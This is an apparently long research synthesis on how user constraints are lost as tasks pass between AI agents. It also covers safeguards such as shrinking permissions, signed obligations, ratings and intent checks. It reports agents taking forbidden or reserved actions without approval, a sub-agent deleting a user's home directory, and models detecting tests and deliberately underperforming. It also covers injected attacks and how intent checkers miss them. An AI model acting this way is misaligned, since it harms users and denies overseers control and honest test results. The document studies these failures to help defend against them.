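A handoff between agents can mention a constraint but no longer present it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents office tasks with an unmet requirement, such as a missing security approval for a document someone wanted to send outside the company. A first agent correctly identified the requirement in all 1,296 runs. A second wrote the handoff to a third, which chose what to do. When the handoff stated the requirement directly, the third agent never took a forbidden action. When the second agent left the missing approval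 for someone further down the chain to sort out, 76.7 percent of the handoffs weakened or lost the requirement, and the third agent took a forbidden action in 60.8 percent of the runs. In one example, the second agent still mentioned the approval but called it a formality.

The researchers chose conditions that were likely to distort the message, such as deadlines or repeated assurances that the risk was low, and had the third agent treat mere caveats as no obstacle, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail. Their experiment in repairing damaged handoffs is more widely useful. Without repairs, the third agent took a forbidden action in 81.2 percent of runs. Adding only the missing requirement lowered this to 73.4 percent, while adding only an explicit statement that the action was blocked lowered it to zero. An agent that reads "security approval is missing" may still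 send the document, so the handoff has to include an explicit prohibition.

### Longer chains

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on longer chains. It uses 600 office tasks in which the user reserves some actions for later approval, but the agents have the tools to take those actions without it. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments without issuing any. Nobody attacks the system, and the agents' only reason to break the rule is their usual tendency to finish the job.

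A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1 percent of the tasks. The rate was 2.7 percent with one level of supervision above the agents that did the work, and 19.8 percent with three levels. The extra levels raised the share of completed tasks by only 4.6 percentage points.

The deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and up to eight working agents instead of two. If each level had added the same independent risk as the first, three levels would have produced a rate of about 8 percent, so something else must have contributed. The number of agents alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since networks of two to eight equal agents without a supervisor took reserved actions in only about 0.7 percent of tasks, however many agents they had. But these networks completed only 86.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 97.1 percent for the hierarchies, so they may have taken fewer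 reserved actions partly because they did less.

Sub-agents have also exceeded what users asked for in real use. Xu and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the request had not authorized. Narrower permissions probably would have prevented the deletion, but a better handoff might not have.

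Wang, Goyal and colleagues followed 12 of their scenarios over three handoffs. When each agent received the whole previous message, little more of the limits was lost after the first handoff, and that loss may have been due to chance. When each agent recalled only part of the message, the score fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Leaks did not rise steadily with the number of handoffs, because later messages sometimes left out the sensitive fact along with the limit. Counting only leaks therefore makes a long chain look better at keeping constraints than it is.

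Sun and colleagues also simulated longer chains. One step of light summarizing weakened or lost 25 percent of the requirements, and summarizing over two, three or four steps weakened or lost all of them. This is weak evidence about the effect of chain length itself, because the longer chains also used different formats and, from three steps on, more pressure to deliver, and because a single model wrote all the steps in one response.

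Studies of repeated rewriting suggest the same. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), language models translated texts back and forth, and longer chains distorted them more. Adding languages or different models often increased the distortion, which is a bad sign for chains of agents from several companies. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through 100 AI retellings and warns that human readers may not notice the changes, or may even reward them.

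According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), theoretical models of people passing a message down a chain predict that it drifts towards what each receiver already expects. If AI agents behave the same way, the constraints most at risk would be those an agent doesn't expect. A booking agent expects almost every customer to have a budget, so a limit on the price of a trip should survive better than a refusal to fly with one airline.

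None of these experiments supports a fixed loss per handoff, such as the 3 percent that Darapaneni and colleagues assume. The measured losses vary too much with the model, the length limit and the wording for a single rate to describe them. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) also offers a mathematical model without measurements. It calculates a risk score from factors such as the number of delegations and how hard an action is to undo. In its main example, a patient consents to daily care from one robot and ends up receiving medication from a third. The score is 0.495, just above the 0.45 at which the system would ask the patient again, but the weights and threshold are illustrative.

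### Whether better models lose less

In Li and Wang's bank tests, one agent found a fact that mattered under the bank's rules, and another agent had to act on it two handoffs later. Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of 16 such facts when the agents worked in sequence and 22 of 26 when a coordinating agent directed the others. GPT-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18 in the same two setups. The samples are small and both models are old, but the gap between the models is too large to be chance. The losses led to opposite errors. Some agents failed to screen a hidden owner, while others reported a harmless customer because the evidence clearing that customer had been lost.

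*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on tasks like the budget in the Lisbon example, where a requirement covers two agents' work and neither can meet it alone. Without any attacker, Qwen3-8B's final decision broke at least one requirement in 62.5 percent of runs with free-text handoffs and 56.2 percent with structured ones, which list the requirements in fixed fields. With structured handoffs, the rate was 8.3 percent for gemma-4-12b and 2.8 percent for gpt-oss-20b.

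Much of Qwen3-8B's failure was unrelated to handoffs. When the researchers supplied a perfect list of requirements and had software check the result, the system still failed to find an acceptable decision in about 40 percent of runs. A weak model may be unable to satisfy a constraint even when it receives it intact.

Newer models often do better, though not always. Across seven model configurations, Sun and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air weakened or lost the requirement in 64.7 percent of runs and the newer GLM-5 in 17.6 percent. GPT-5.4 did so in 2.9 percent of runs without reasoning and 17.6 percent when it reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in more than 55 percent of runs, with or without reasoning. Tight word caps also hurt strong models. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave the 25-word cap to a flagship model, which they do not name in their comparison, its limits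 scored 0.53, slightly below all three of the other models. The models named in these studies are older or smaller than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

A strong model at the top of the chain does not ensure that the agents below it respect a user's constraint. When Xu and colleagues combined a strong lead agent with weaker sub-agents, the agents took reserved actions in 12.5 percent of tasks, compared with 0.6 percent when the strong model filled every role. In a chain of companies, the user chooses only the first model. Testing a model alone can also be misleading, since *Delegated Misalignment* found that most of the six models it tested carried out harmful tasks more often when the tasks came from another agent.

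Some researchers doubt that better models will solve the problem. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models will not be enough, because even an organization of capable individuals can fail if it is badly structured.

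The classification doesn't show how often constraints disappear. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same scheme, puts disobeying the task's instructions at 11.8 percent and withholding information from another agent at 0.8 percent. A summary that leaves out the user's constraint could fall under either category, or under loss of conversation history. A successor, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only discussions between agents that ended in a wrong answer. It could miss a case where a booking agent finds a good flight on an airline the user ruled out, because the result may look like a success unless someone checks it against the original request.

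### Chains with several owners

None of the studies cited here measures how much of a constraint is lost at each level of the chain when the agents have different owners. The researchers ran their own agents and could read the messages between them. *MasDrift* comes closest because one of its teams combined different models, but the agents did not belong to different companies, so none had a hidden instruction from an owner with other interests.

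When the agents in a chain belong to different owners, more of the user's constraints could get lost, for the same reasons that a supplier signs a clause and doesn't pass it on. Different owners could also reduce the losses. An insurer's agent may have strict instructions about health data because the law requires them, and it might refuse to forward a diagnosis even if the handoff never mentioned the user's wishes. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the constraint. Many companies have their own rules about health data, but hardly any would have a rule against flying with Northline.

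Finding the faulty handoff would also be harder. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several methods for finding which agent made a mistake and at which step. These methods rely mainly on a record of what the agents did. In the Lisbon example, the travel company, the wholesaler and the ticket seller each hold part of that record, and none of them has an obvious reason to show it to the others or to the traveler.

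Without access to these records, researchers could still measure how often constraints are lost across the whole chain. They could run the first and last agents themselves, with other companies running the agents in between, and give the first agent a set of harmless constraints and an invented medical detail. By comparing what the first agent was given with what the last one received over many runs, they could find out how often each constraint arrived and whether the medical detail leaked to the last agent. They could not tell which company had lost a constraint or revealed the detail.

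## Tools for binding AI agents further down the chain

When agents from four companies handle a booking, the traveler can hardly find out which one lost an instruction. Researchers have therefore proposed tools that apply when one agent hands a task to the next, for instance by limiting what the next agent can do or recording what it agreed to. Almost all of these tools are easier to use when one company runs every agent in the chain.

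### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent needs permission to read a file, send a message or make a payment, and software can check each of these actions before it happens. Under the narrowing of authority, an agent's permissions are the overlap between what the previous agent held and what its own role allows. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, expresses this rule as

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ⊓ Roleᵢ

Sᵢ specifies the resources the i-th agent in the chain may use, the actions it may take, the kinds of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it must not perform. Combining two such sets of rules with ⊓ keeps only the resources, actions and data types that both allow, and every combination of actions that either forbids. An agent therefore can't have broader permissions or fewer prohibitions than the agent before it in the chain.

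Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to get a boiler repaired. The assistant can use a calendar, the tenancy file and a bank account, and is allowed to read, send messages and pay. It hands the scheduling to a second agent, whose role covers calendars and address books and allows it to read, send messages and edit. The second agent gets only the permissions that both have, so it can use the calendar, but only to read and send messages. It can't open the landlord's address book, because the assistant never had access to it, and it can't pay anyone, because its role doesn't include payments.

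Muruaga adds six limits that can be lowered but never raised as the task moves down the chain. They cover the number of handoffs, the total damage agents could do, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, actions that combine different domains, and computing costs. If the landlord allows two handoffs, the second agent can pass the task on once more and the third can't pass it on at all.

Each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the harm an agent could do with it, and these scores count toward the ceiling on damage. An agent can reach a resource only if it has permission and the resource's score fits within what remains of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1 and 0.4 already used, an agent can't reach a bank account with a score of 0.8. The amount used carries over to later agents in the chain, so no agent can reach anything that was out of reach for the agent above it. If an attacker takes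 over the fourth agent, the damage stays within that agent's limits.

Spending permissions need more care. Suppose the landlord allows $600 in total, and the assistant has spent $250 and then permits each of two sub-agents to spend up to the remaining $350. Each permission is narrower than the original, but together the agents could bring the total to $950. According to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a spending limit on a token, the digital pass that carries a permission, applies to that token alone and is not a running balance. To stay within $600, the assistant has to split the $350 between the sub-agents, or every payment has to go through one shared account that tracks what is left.

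Forbidding certain combinations of actions can prevent harm that no single permission rules out. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak a file without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's software tracks what the agents have done in a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair.

To test the software, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly into an agent's work, so the results did not depend on whether the model resisted. Attempts to leak data to outsiders succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases without the software, depending on the field, and in none with it. The software cut the success rate from 38.6 to 4 percent for attempts to destroy data, and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for attempts to manipulate records. A separate test included 510 attacks aimed at direct harm. About 60 percent of these still got through, because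 each needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take.

Under this protection, the share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky steps, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The protection also depends on someone writing the right rules. When Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair, the success rate of data theft in one test rose from zero to about 40 percent.

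Narrowing permissions suits constraints on conduct that concern a particular action, such as "don't delete anything", and constraints on process, such as a rule that a person must approve each payment. It does much less to control information an agent already has. A user who has revealed a diagnosis to an insurer's agent can't take it back by narrowing the agent's permissions, and the agent doesn't need the user's permission to write to the insurer's own database.

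All actions also have to pass through software that checks them. One company can place this software as a gateway between its agents and their tools, but when a chain crosses companies, the service at the end has to verify the permissions itself. In *AgentCap* (2026), every agent that delegates signs the narrower permission it passes on, and the verifier checks the signatures from the last agent back to the first. The system rejects any request that would widen a permission. If someone revokes the permission at one link, all the permissions below it stop working too.

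Most existing services can't handle a request that has passed through several agents. According to *CAPMAS* (2026), they are built for tokens with a single identity, so the request must either be presented as coming from just one of the agents or fail. The paper's design uses tokens whose permissions each agent can narrow without contacting the issuer, which helps when agents split up tasks quickly.

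### Who may appoint a sub-agent

An assistant that is allowed to use a calendar may or may not be allowed to bring in another agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) specifies this with a number, K. If K = 0, the agent must do the work itself, and if K = 1, it can pass the task on once.

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies its rules to AI, relying mainly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law. An agent can typically appoint a sub-agent only if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents, or if the agent can't reach the principal in an emergency and has to act to protect the principal's interests.

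The emergency exception should rarely apply to an AI assistant, because it can usually message its user. Consent is harder to judge. Someone who tells an assistant to book a trip presumably expects it to deal with a travel company, but may not expect a wholesaler, a ticket seller and their agents to handle the details.

Under the same rules, an agent that appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. This would give the user one party to hold responsible, however long the chain. But legally, only a person, an organization or a government can be an agent. The rules therefore apply to AI agents by analogy, and a court would have to decide which company is responsible for the assistant.

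The responsibility may also end early in the chain. The law distinguishes a sub-agent from a service provider that acts for neither side, and the same firm can change roles during a transaction. An airline that sells a seat is not acting for the traveler, but a wholesaler that chooses the airline might be. If the wholesaler is not, the travel company may not be responsible for the wholesaler's conduct.

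Kolt leaves open whether an AI sub-agent would have to report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal, who usually knows much less about what it is doing. Other open questions are what a sub-agent should do when those two have conflicting interests, and whether an AI agent should be allowed to appoint a human. The law also cannot rely on its usual incentives, because bonuses and penalties work on people who care about money, and AI agents often fail for lack of competence. Any penalty would therefore have to fall on the companies that build or run them.

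### An agent that vouches for its sub-agent

Making the appointing agent responsible does little if that agent doesn't check the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how it could do so in a chain where agent A hires B and B hires C. B monitors C and writes a short report, for example that C finished its task with a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of computing time. B signs this report, called an attestation, and sends it to A with an update on its own progress.

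When A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal who C is. A therefore judges how well B checks C's work rather than inspecting the work itself. An outside party can help by certifying B's methods. At the end, A examines B's own contribution and the signed statements B has collected. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims compensation from B, and B can try to recover it from C.

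Attestations suit constraints on process, because B can confirm that C ran a test or obtained an approval. For constraints on conduct, their reliability depends on how much of C's behavior B can observe. If C keeps a copy of a diagnosis, B may never notice. An attestation with a genuine signature can therefore be false, just as a genuine tag on a bag of ore can be. B also has a reason to omit C's failures, because it is liable for them.

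A could test B by repeating some of B's checks on C. Suppose C broke a constraint in 10 percent of its tasks and B reported no problems. A random sample of 50 tasks would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one violation. But A would need access to C's work, which attestations were supposed to make unnecessary.

Cryptography can partly solve this problem. C can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. A can also require C to work in a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that lets A confirm which program is running. This comes closer to binding C's conduct than a zero-knowledge proof does, because A can refuse to send the diagnosis to a program that would store it.

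Such checks take time and money. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety could become a luxury, and that agents competing on price or speed will skip expensive checks unless rules require some of them, for example for payments and health data.

Another proposal for long chains is "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. A travel company that accepts responsibility would have to pay for a mistake by an insurer's agent that the user has never heard of. This would give it good reason to choose its partners carefully, though compensation can't undo some harms, such as the leak of a diagnosis.

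### A signed obligation at each handoff

To decide who is at fault, someone has to know what each agent agreed to do. An agent may have valid permission to book a flight and still book one to the wrong airport. In *RAILS*, De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) propose a clearing system that separates whether an agent was allowed to act from whether it did what it promised.

In this system, the parties first sign an obligation that software can read. It lists the task, the required and forbidden actions, the tests for success and the kinds of evidence that will count. While the agent works, receipts, logs and test results go into a record that shows any later changes to it. Several checkers, which may be people or software, then assess whether the agent completed the task and followed the rules, who is at fault and how large the loss is.

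The result determines who gets paid. Any significant payment must rest on evidence at least as strong as the parties agreed to accept, so if they ruled out an agent's own word, the agent can't get paid on its word alone. This guarantee covers only the type of evidence, so a receipt from a third party may meet the standard and still be wrong.

In a longer chain, the agents would need to write a new obligation at each handoff. Suppose a user forbids sharing health data, the task passes through three handoffs, and the last agent shares the data anyway. If the first two obligations include the ban but the third doesn't, the agent that wrote the third is at fault. If all three include it, the last agent is at fault. If the first obligation lacks it, the user's own assistant left it out.

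*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a design for US government agencies that is meant to prevent such omissions. A central service issues a signed token for each handoff, and the token must include every policy from the start of the chain. When a task moves to another organization, the service adds that organization's rules without removing any existing ones. Each token also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an investigator can trace a harmful action back to the person who started the chain.

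Carrying the policies in the token keeps constraints from being lost in summaries, because no agent can leave them out when it rewrites the task. But the policies in Patil's system are standard government security controls. Someone would have to translate a wish such as "don't fly with Northline" into a form the software recognizes, and the next agent would still have to obey it. The method also doesn't suit constraints that are private.

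Every organization in the chain has to accept tokens from the same service. Agencies of one government could agree on a service, but a travel company, an insurer and an airline in different countries have no obvious one that they all trust. The organizations would also have to keep records that might prove them at fault, much as a supplier that signs a flow-down clause has to report its own violations.

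### Rating a chain by its weakest member

An agent can also choose its sub-agents by how they did on earlier tests. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes to rate agents on whether they keep to constraints, resist false information and change their behavior when an ethical dilemma calls for it. An agent's rating depends on its worst result, so it can't make up for ignoring instructions by being well informed. The same principle applies to a chain of m agents:

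chain rating = min(rating₁, rating₂, …, ratingₘ)

If three agents have ratings of 4, 4 and 2, the chain may accept only tasks that require a rating of 2 or less. This stops a highly rated agent from winning sensitive work and handing it to an unqualified one. A delegating agent is also liable if its sub-agent breaks a constraint, and the delegation goes on its record.

Baxi makes ratings decline over time by multiplying each test score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the test and λ sets the rate of decline. If λ is 0.1 per month, a score of 0.90 counts as only 0.67 after three months, and an agent that needs 0.70 has to take the test again. Agents also face random audits, which are more frequent at higher ratings, and any change to an agent's model cancels its rating.

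Ratings can cover conduct that leaves no trace, such as keeping information confidential, because a tester can give the agent an invented secret and see whether the agent reveals it. But a good test result only predicts how the agent will behave and does not restrict what it can do.

Rating a chain by its weakest member can also make a long chain look much safer than it is. If each of five agents keeps a constraint 90 percent of the time, and they fail independently, all five keep it only 59 percent of the time. A chain of two such agents would get the same rating, although both keep the constraint 81 percent of the time. A buyer of agent services would need to know the chain's length as well as its rating.

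Instructions also get shorter as they move down a chain. In Baxi's earlier tests of nine models, violations were most common when instructions were about 27 words long, a plausible length for a handoff. The proposed rating therefore uses an agent's worst result across five levels of shortening. This makes it more relevant to delegation than a rating based on complete instructions, though it still measures each agent alone.

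The calculation works only if every agent in the chain has a verifiable identity and a current rating from a tester that the others trust. It is impossible if an owner hides its sub-agents from its customers. The design also excludes any task whose constraints software can't verify, such as open-ended research.

### Checking that a sub-task still matches the request

An agent with narrow permissions and a good rating can still do something its user never wanted. Intent checks are meant to catch this by comparing each sub-task or action with the original request. In Muruaga's system, whoever starts the task states its purpose, the resources and actions within its scope, and anything off limits. The software blocks or flags whatever doesn't fit. Patil uses a language model to judge whether a sub-task contradicts the original goal.

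Software can enforce a permission limit exactly, because it only has to compare lists of permitted actions, such as "pay". But whether a task fits someone's intention depends on what the task means. One of Patil's examples is the instruction "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility". An agent could follow it by carrying out an ordinary review or by looking for excuses to turn people away, and the checker can't tell from the words which the agent will do.

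Patil concludes that no fixed procedure can avoid both missed violations and false alarms when agents write their instructions in ordinary language. Patil bases this on eight examples and an analogy to a theorem about computer programs. The argument is plausible but not a mathematical proof, as Patil partly concedes.

The test results fit this view. Patil's checker caught almost none of the harmful sub-tasks at first, but nearly nine in ten after training on 190 examples from government work. Against determined attackers, it caught only a small minority, while the permission limits held every time.

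False alarms are a problem too. On its own, the trained checker flagged about 12 percent of harmless sub-tasks. If 10 out of 1,000 sub-tasks were harmful, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 120 others. A person who had to review every alarm would soon stop reading them carefully.

Patil's full system, which combines the intent check with limits on actions and outputs, did much better, stopping all 150 attacks in the main test and raising no false alarms in 366 harmless cases. But the limits alone achieved the same result, so this test does not show that the intent check added anything. Patil also designed the test, and real attackers may be more inventive.

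In Muruaga's tests, the intent check accounted for most of the fall in destroyed data and manipulated records. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved the same kind of action as the user's own task. A false calendar entry, for example, is hard to tell from a real one if the user has asked the agent to add entries.

An intent check needs the original request, or at least a faithful summary of its purpose. That is easy to provide within one company, but an agent at another company may never receive the request, and often shouldn't for privacy reasons.

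### What is in use by late 2026

Of these tools, only basic permission limits are in common use. Many services rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app limited access to an account, and the large cloud providers let companies restrict which tools an agent can call. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources up to mid-2026 and found these controls too coarse for delegation. Permission to read files doesn't specify what the agent may use them for, who it may share them with, or when the task ends. The service at the end of the chain can identify the agent calling it, but not what the user allowed.

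Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, can issue a narrower token for the next agent and record who is acting for whom. But the agent has to contact the issuer each time, and according to Muruaga, the standard doesn't force permissions to shrink at each handoff.

The common protocols for AI agents also leave gaps. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the A2A protocol, which agents use to find one another and exchange tasks, had no standard place for a chain of signatures in February 2026. It also treated a task as complete once the agent had marked it so. The payment protocol AP2 provided signed mandates that cap an agent's spending, but no way to check the quality of the work. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* reports that by October a draft internet standard could pass the identities of the user and the acting agent along a chain, but didn't track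 how much of a shared budget remained.

| Tool | Closest thing deployed or published as a standard | Prototypes and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing of authority | OAuth, token exchange, cloud access controls | Muruaga's software, *AgentCap*, *CAPMAS* |
| Attestation between agents | – | Tomašev and colleagues' framework |
| Signed obligations | AP2 spending mandates | De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's specification, Patil's prototype |
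| Weakest-member ratings | – | Baxi's formal model |
| Intent checks | – | Muruaga's and Patil's prototypes |

Narrowing permissions is the tool most likely to spread from one company to the next. A company that controls something valuable, such as a bank or an airline, can refuse any agent without a valid chain of permissions, so agents will have to provide one to get access. Nobody has such power over an agent that has already received a user's health data.

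## Which causes of failure in supply chains also exist among AI agents

A bank can refuse an agent without valid permissions, much as a customs officer can refuse goods. But many supply chain failures had causes that permissions do not address, such as smelters that hide their sources and buyers that prefer not to know about them. Whether agents will fail in the same ways depends largely on who owns them.

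Suppose a publisher asks its AI assistant to have an unpublished novel translated, and tells it that nobody may keep the text or train a model on it. The assistant gives the job to a translation agent, which has a proofreading agent check the translation. The proofreading agent sends difficult passages to an agent that specializes in regional slang. We call this a one-owner chain if a single company runs all four agents, and a many-owner chain if four companies run one each.

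### How far researchers take the comparison

Several researchers describe AI as the product of a supply chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limited view each company has of the rest of its chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite a comparison with manufacturing, where one firm builds parts for another firm's product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a way for firms to outsource technology, data and expertise they could not afford to develop themselves, but warns that these chains differ in many ways from traditional ones.

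In these papers, "supply chain" mostly means the companies that build, adapt and host a model. A delegation chain passes on a task rather than a component, but the two kinds of chain overlap. If each of the four companies in the example rents a model from one firm and computing power from another, up to twelve companies are involved in the translation.

The table gives a judgment on whether each cause of failure also exists among AI agents. These judgments are inferred from evidence on supply chains and agents, not measured.

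| Cause of failure in supply chains | One owner | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| A broken constraint leaves no trace in the product | Yes, but the owner's logs can reveal it | Yes, and each company holds its own logs |
| Middlemen hide their sources | Hardly | Yes |
| The certifier depends on those it certifies | Yes, if the owner tests its own agents | Yes, if owners choose and pay the tester |
| Inputs are mixed | Yes, but the owner can rerun the work | Yes |
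| The buyer gains from not knowing | If the constraint protects outsiders | If the constraint protects outsiders |
| The supplier can sell to someone else | No | Yes, at very little cost |
| A local power controls the far end | Rarely | Sometimes |

### Missing traces and mixed inputs

The publisher can't tell from the finished translation whether the proofreading company kept a copy of the novel. Nothing goes missing when a text is copied, whereas stolen ore leaves a shortage in the warehouse. The publisher could plant an invented sentence in the manuscript and later check whether other companies' models can complete it. If one can, its developer probably trained it on the novel. If none can, a developer may still have trained a model on the novel, because a model can train on a book without memorizing a given sentence.

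If one company runs all four agents, it can see from its logs that one of them saved the file. If several companies run them, the same record may exist, but it is in the logs of the company that saved the file.

AI systems also mix the contributions of many companies, much as smelters mix ore from many mines. Neumann and Singh borrow the image of a blended soup, in which nobody may be able to tell which ingredient is bad, and the fault may lie in the combination. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a third writes a reply to match. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report, although no single component has obviously failed.

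Companies' hidden instructions to a model combine in the same way. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organization in the chain can see only the instructions it added. If the model begins to show bias against some group, an organization can't tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's, or the combination.

Mixing is easier to avoid with text than with metal. Smelting every mine's ore separately would be expensive, but software can keep the publisher's exact sentence in a separate field from whatever the agents add. A company that owns the whole chain can also rerun the job without one component and see whether the fault disappears. Neither method helps once a model has trained on the novel, because it is very hard to remove one book's influence from a trained model.

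### Middlemen that keep quiet

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company that uses an AI system may not know its risks. Its suppliers may withhold what they know, probably to protect commercial secrets. A supplier may not realize that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact. Because of the last two reasons, some risks would remain unknown even if every supplier disclosed everything it knew.

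In the chip industry, some of the secrecy comes from the most powerful buyers. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) reports that lead firms use trade secrecy terms and non-disclosure agreements to keep their suppliers silent, while technology companies further down the chain have little idea where the materials come from. A translation company could silence its proofreader in the same way. It may have more reason to do so than a component maker, because a customer's software could find the proofreader and hire it directly in seconds.

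A company has no such reason to hide its agents from one another. But one part of a company can still fail to pass information to another, as when Jaguar Land Rover's parent company did not forward a supplier's warning to the US subsidiary.

A principal is worse off working through a middleman, even an honest one. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) is an economic model of a principal, such as a firm trying to control dealings further along its supply chain, who deals with an agent through a delegate. The delegate and the agent each have private information. The principal can't communicate with the agent and can only limit which sets of terms the delegate may offer.

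The terms the delegate picks reveal part of what the delegate knows, and the agent can react to it. The terms therefore have to make honesty worthwhile for the agent whatever the delegate knows. A principal who deals with both directly only needs honesty to be worthwhile on average.

Suppose honesty earns the proofreading company $30 on a large order and costs it $10 on a small one, and the two sizes are equally common. If the company can't tell them apart, it gains $10 per order on average by being honest. But if the translation company's offer reveals that the order is small, honesty loses money, and the publisher needs terms that reward honesty on small orders too. The model assumes that the parties respond to incentives, so it fits the companies that own agents better than the agents themselves.

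### Certifiers and willful ignorance

A company that tests its own agents has an even stronger conflict of interest than the industry schemes that audit smelters and tag ore. When the agents in a chain have many owners, the conflict of interest depends largely on who chooses and pays the tester.

Baxi's rule of rating a chain by its weakest member also stops agents with different weaknesses from dividing work so that each avoids the tests it would fail. But the rule depends on accurate ratings, so it doesn't protect against a tester that marks generously to keep its customers. Agents' owners could switch to a lenient tester as easily as Rwandan exporters switched tagging schemes.

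A tester of AI agents is easier to check than a mine auditor, because a second tester can repeat the test without traveling. But both tests could still mislead, because an agent may behave differently when tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models could detect a test, and in some cases deliberately did worse on it or otherwise adapted their behavior. A Chinese factory that knows the date of its audit can also change its behavior for the occasion.

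The publisher has every reason to find out who kept its novel, but a company has less reason to investigate when a constraint protects someone else. If a marketing firm tells its agents to respect people's privacy, it may still prefer not to know how a sub-agent found a cheap list of addresses. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that companies may take responsibility only for the parts they control directly and ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

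US law gives principals less reason to stay ignorant about their agents. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a principal can be liable for negligent hiring if it takes on an agent without reasonable checks on how the agent works, and for negligent supervision if it does not take reasonable steps to monitor it.

Suppose checking the sub-agent costs the marketing firm $5,000 and has a one-in-five chance of uncovering a violation that costs $40,000 to fix. Checking then costs $13,000 on average. If the law punishes only known violations, the firm saves money by not checking. If the law also punishes firms that fail to check, and the expected penalty exceeds $13,000, checking is cheaper.

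Courts may find such penalties hard to apply to AI. Reed and colleagues point out that liability for an agent or a machine depends on what its user could have foreseen, and they cite an argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable. A firm that never checked for problems could then claim that checking would not have helped.

### Other customers and local powers

A sub-agent in a chain with one owner has no customers of its own. In a chain with many owners, a proofreading company that loses the publisher's business can find other customers, much as sellers of Congolese ore found other buyers when the phone brands left.

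The company can also serve strict and lax customers at the same time. A solar manufacturer that reserves clean material for the United States will run short if enough other countries demand it too, and will then have to change its purchasing. A software company can run one copy of its agent that deletes every text and another that keeps them, without ever running short of the first. The publisher may not mind, since its own novel is safe. But a customer that wants to end a practice altogether, as Congress wanted to end trade in goods made with forced labor, can't count on a shortage to make the company change.

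A government can order a company on its territory to hand over data and stay silent about it, though no armed group decides whether an agent may answer a question. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that chains cross borders and that companies can take advantage of differences between countries' rules. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that a handful of companies control much of the computing capacity behind AI, so power may also be concentrated in the middle of the chain. Such a company could be a good place for checks, but it could also block them for everyone who depends on it.

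Some agent chains also end with a person. Kolt cites a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Ride-hailing and delivery companies already assign work by algorithm, and Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing body of research linking these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. If the slang agent pays freelancers by the phrase, a rule against underpaying them runs into the same problems as a rule about factory wages several tiers away, because the publisher doesn't know who the freelancers are and they haven't heard of the rule.

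### Why agents may be easier to bind

A company can often replay an agent's work. It can give the agent the same message 100 times with the publisher's ban and 100 times without it, and see whether the ban makes any difference. The replay is imperfect because models vary from run to run and websites change. Still, a buyer of tantalum has no comparable test, because nobody can replay a month at a mine.

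Inspecting handoffs between agents also costs far less than sending auditors to a distant factory. Suppose a company's agents make a million handoffs a month, and another model can check a handoff for two cents. Checking 10,000 of them would cost $200. If one handoff in 1,000 breaks a constraint and the model detects only half of these violations, the company should still find about five, and its chance of finding none is less than 1 percent.

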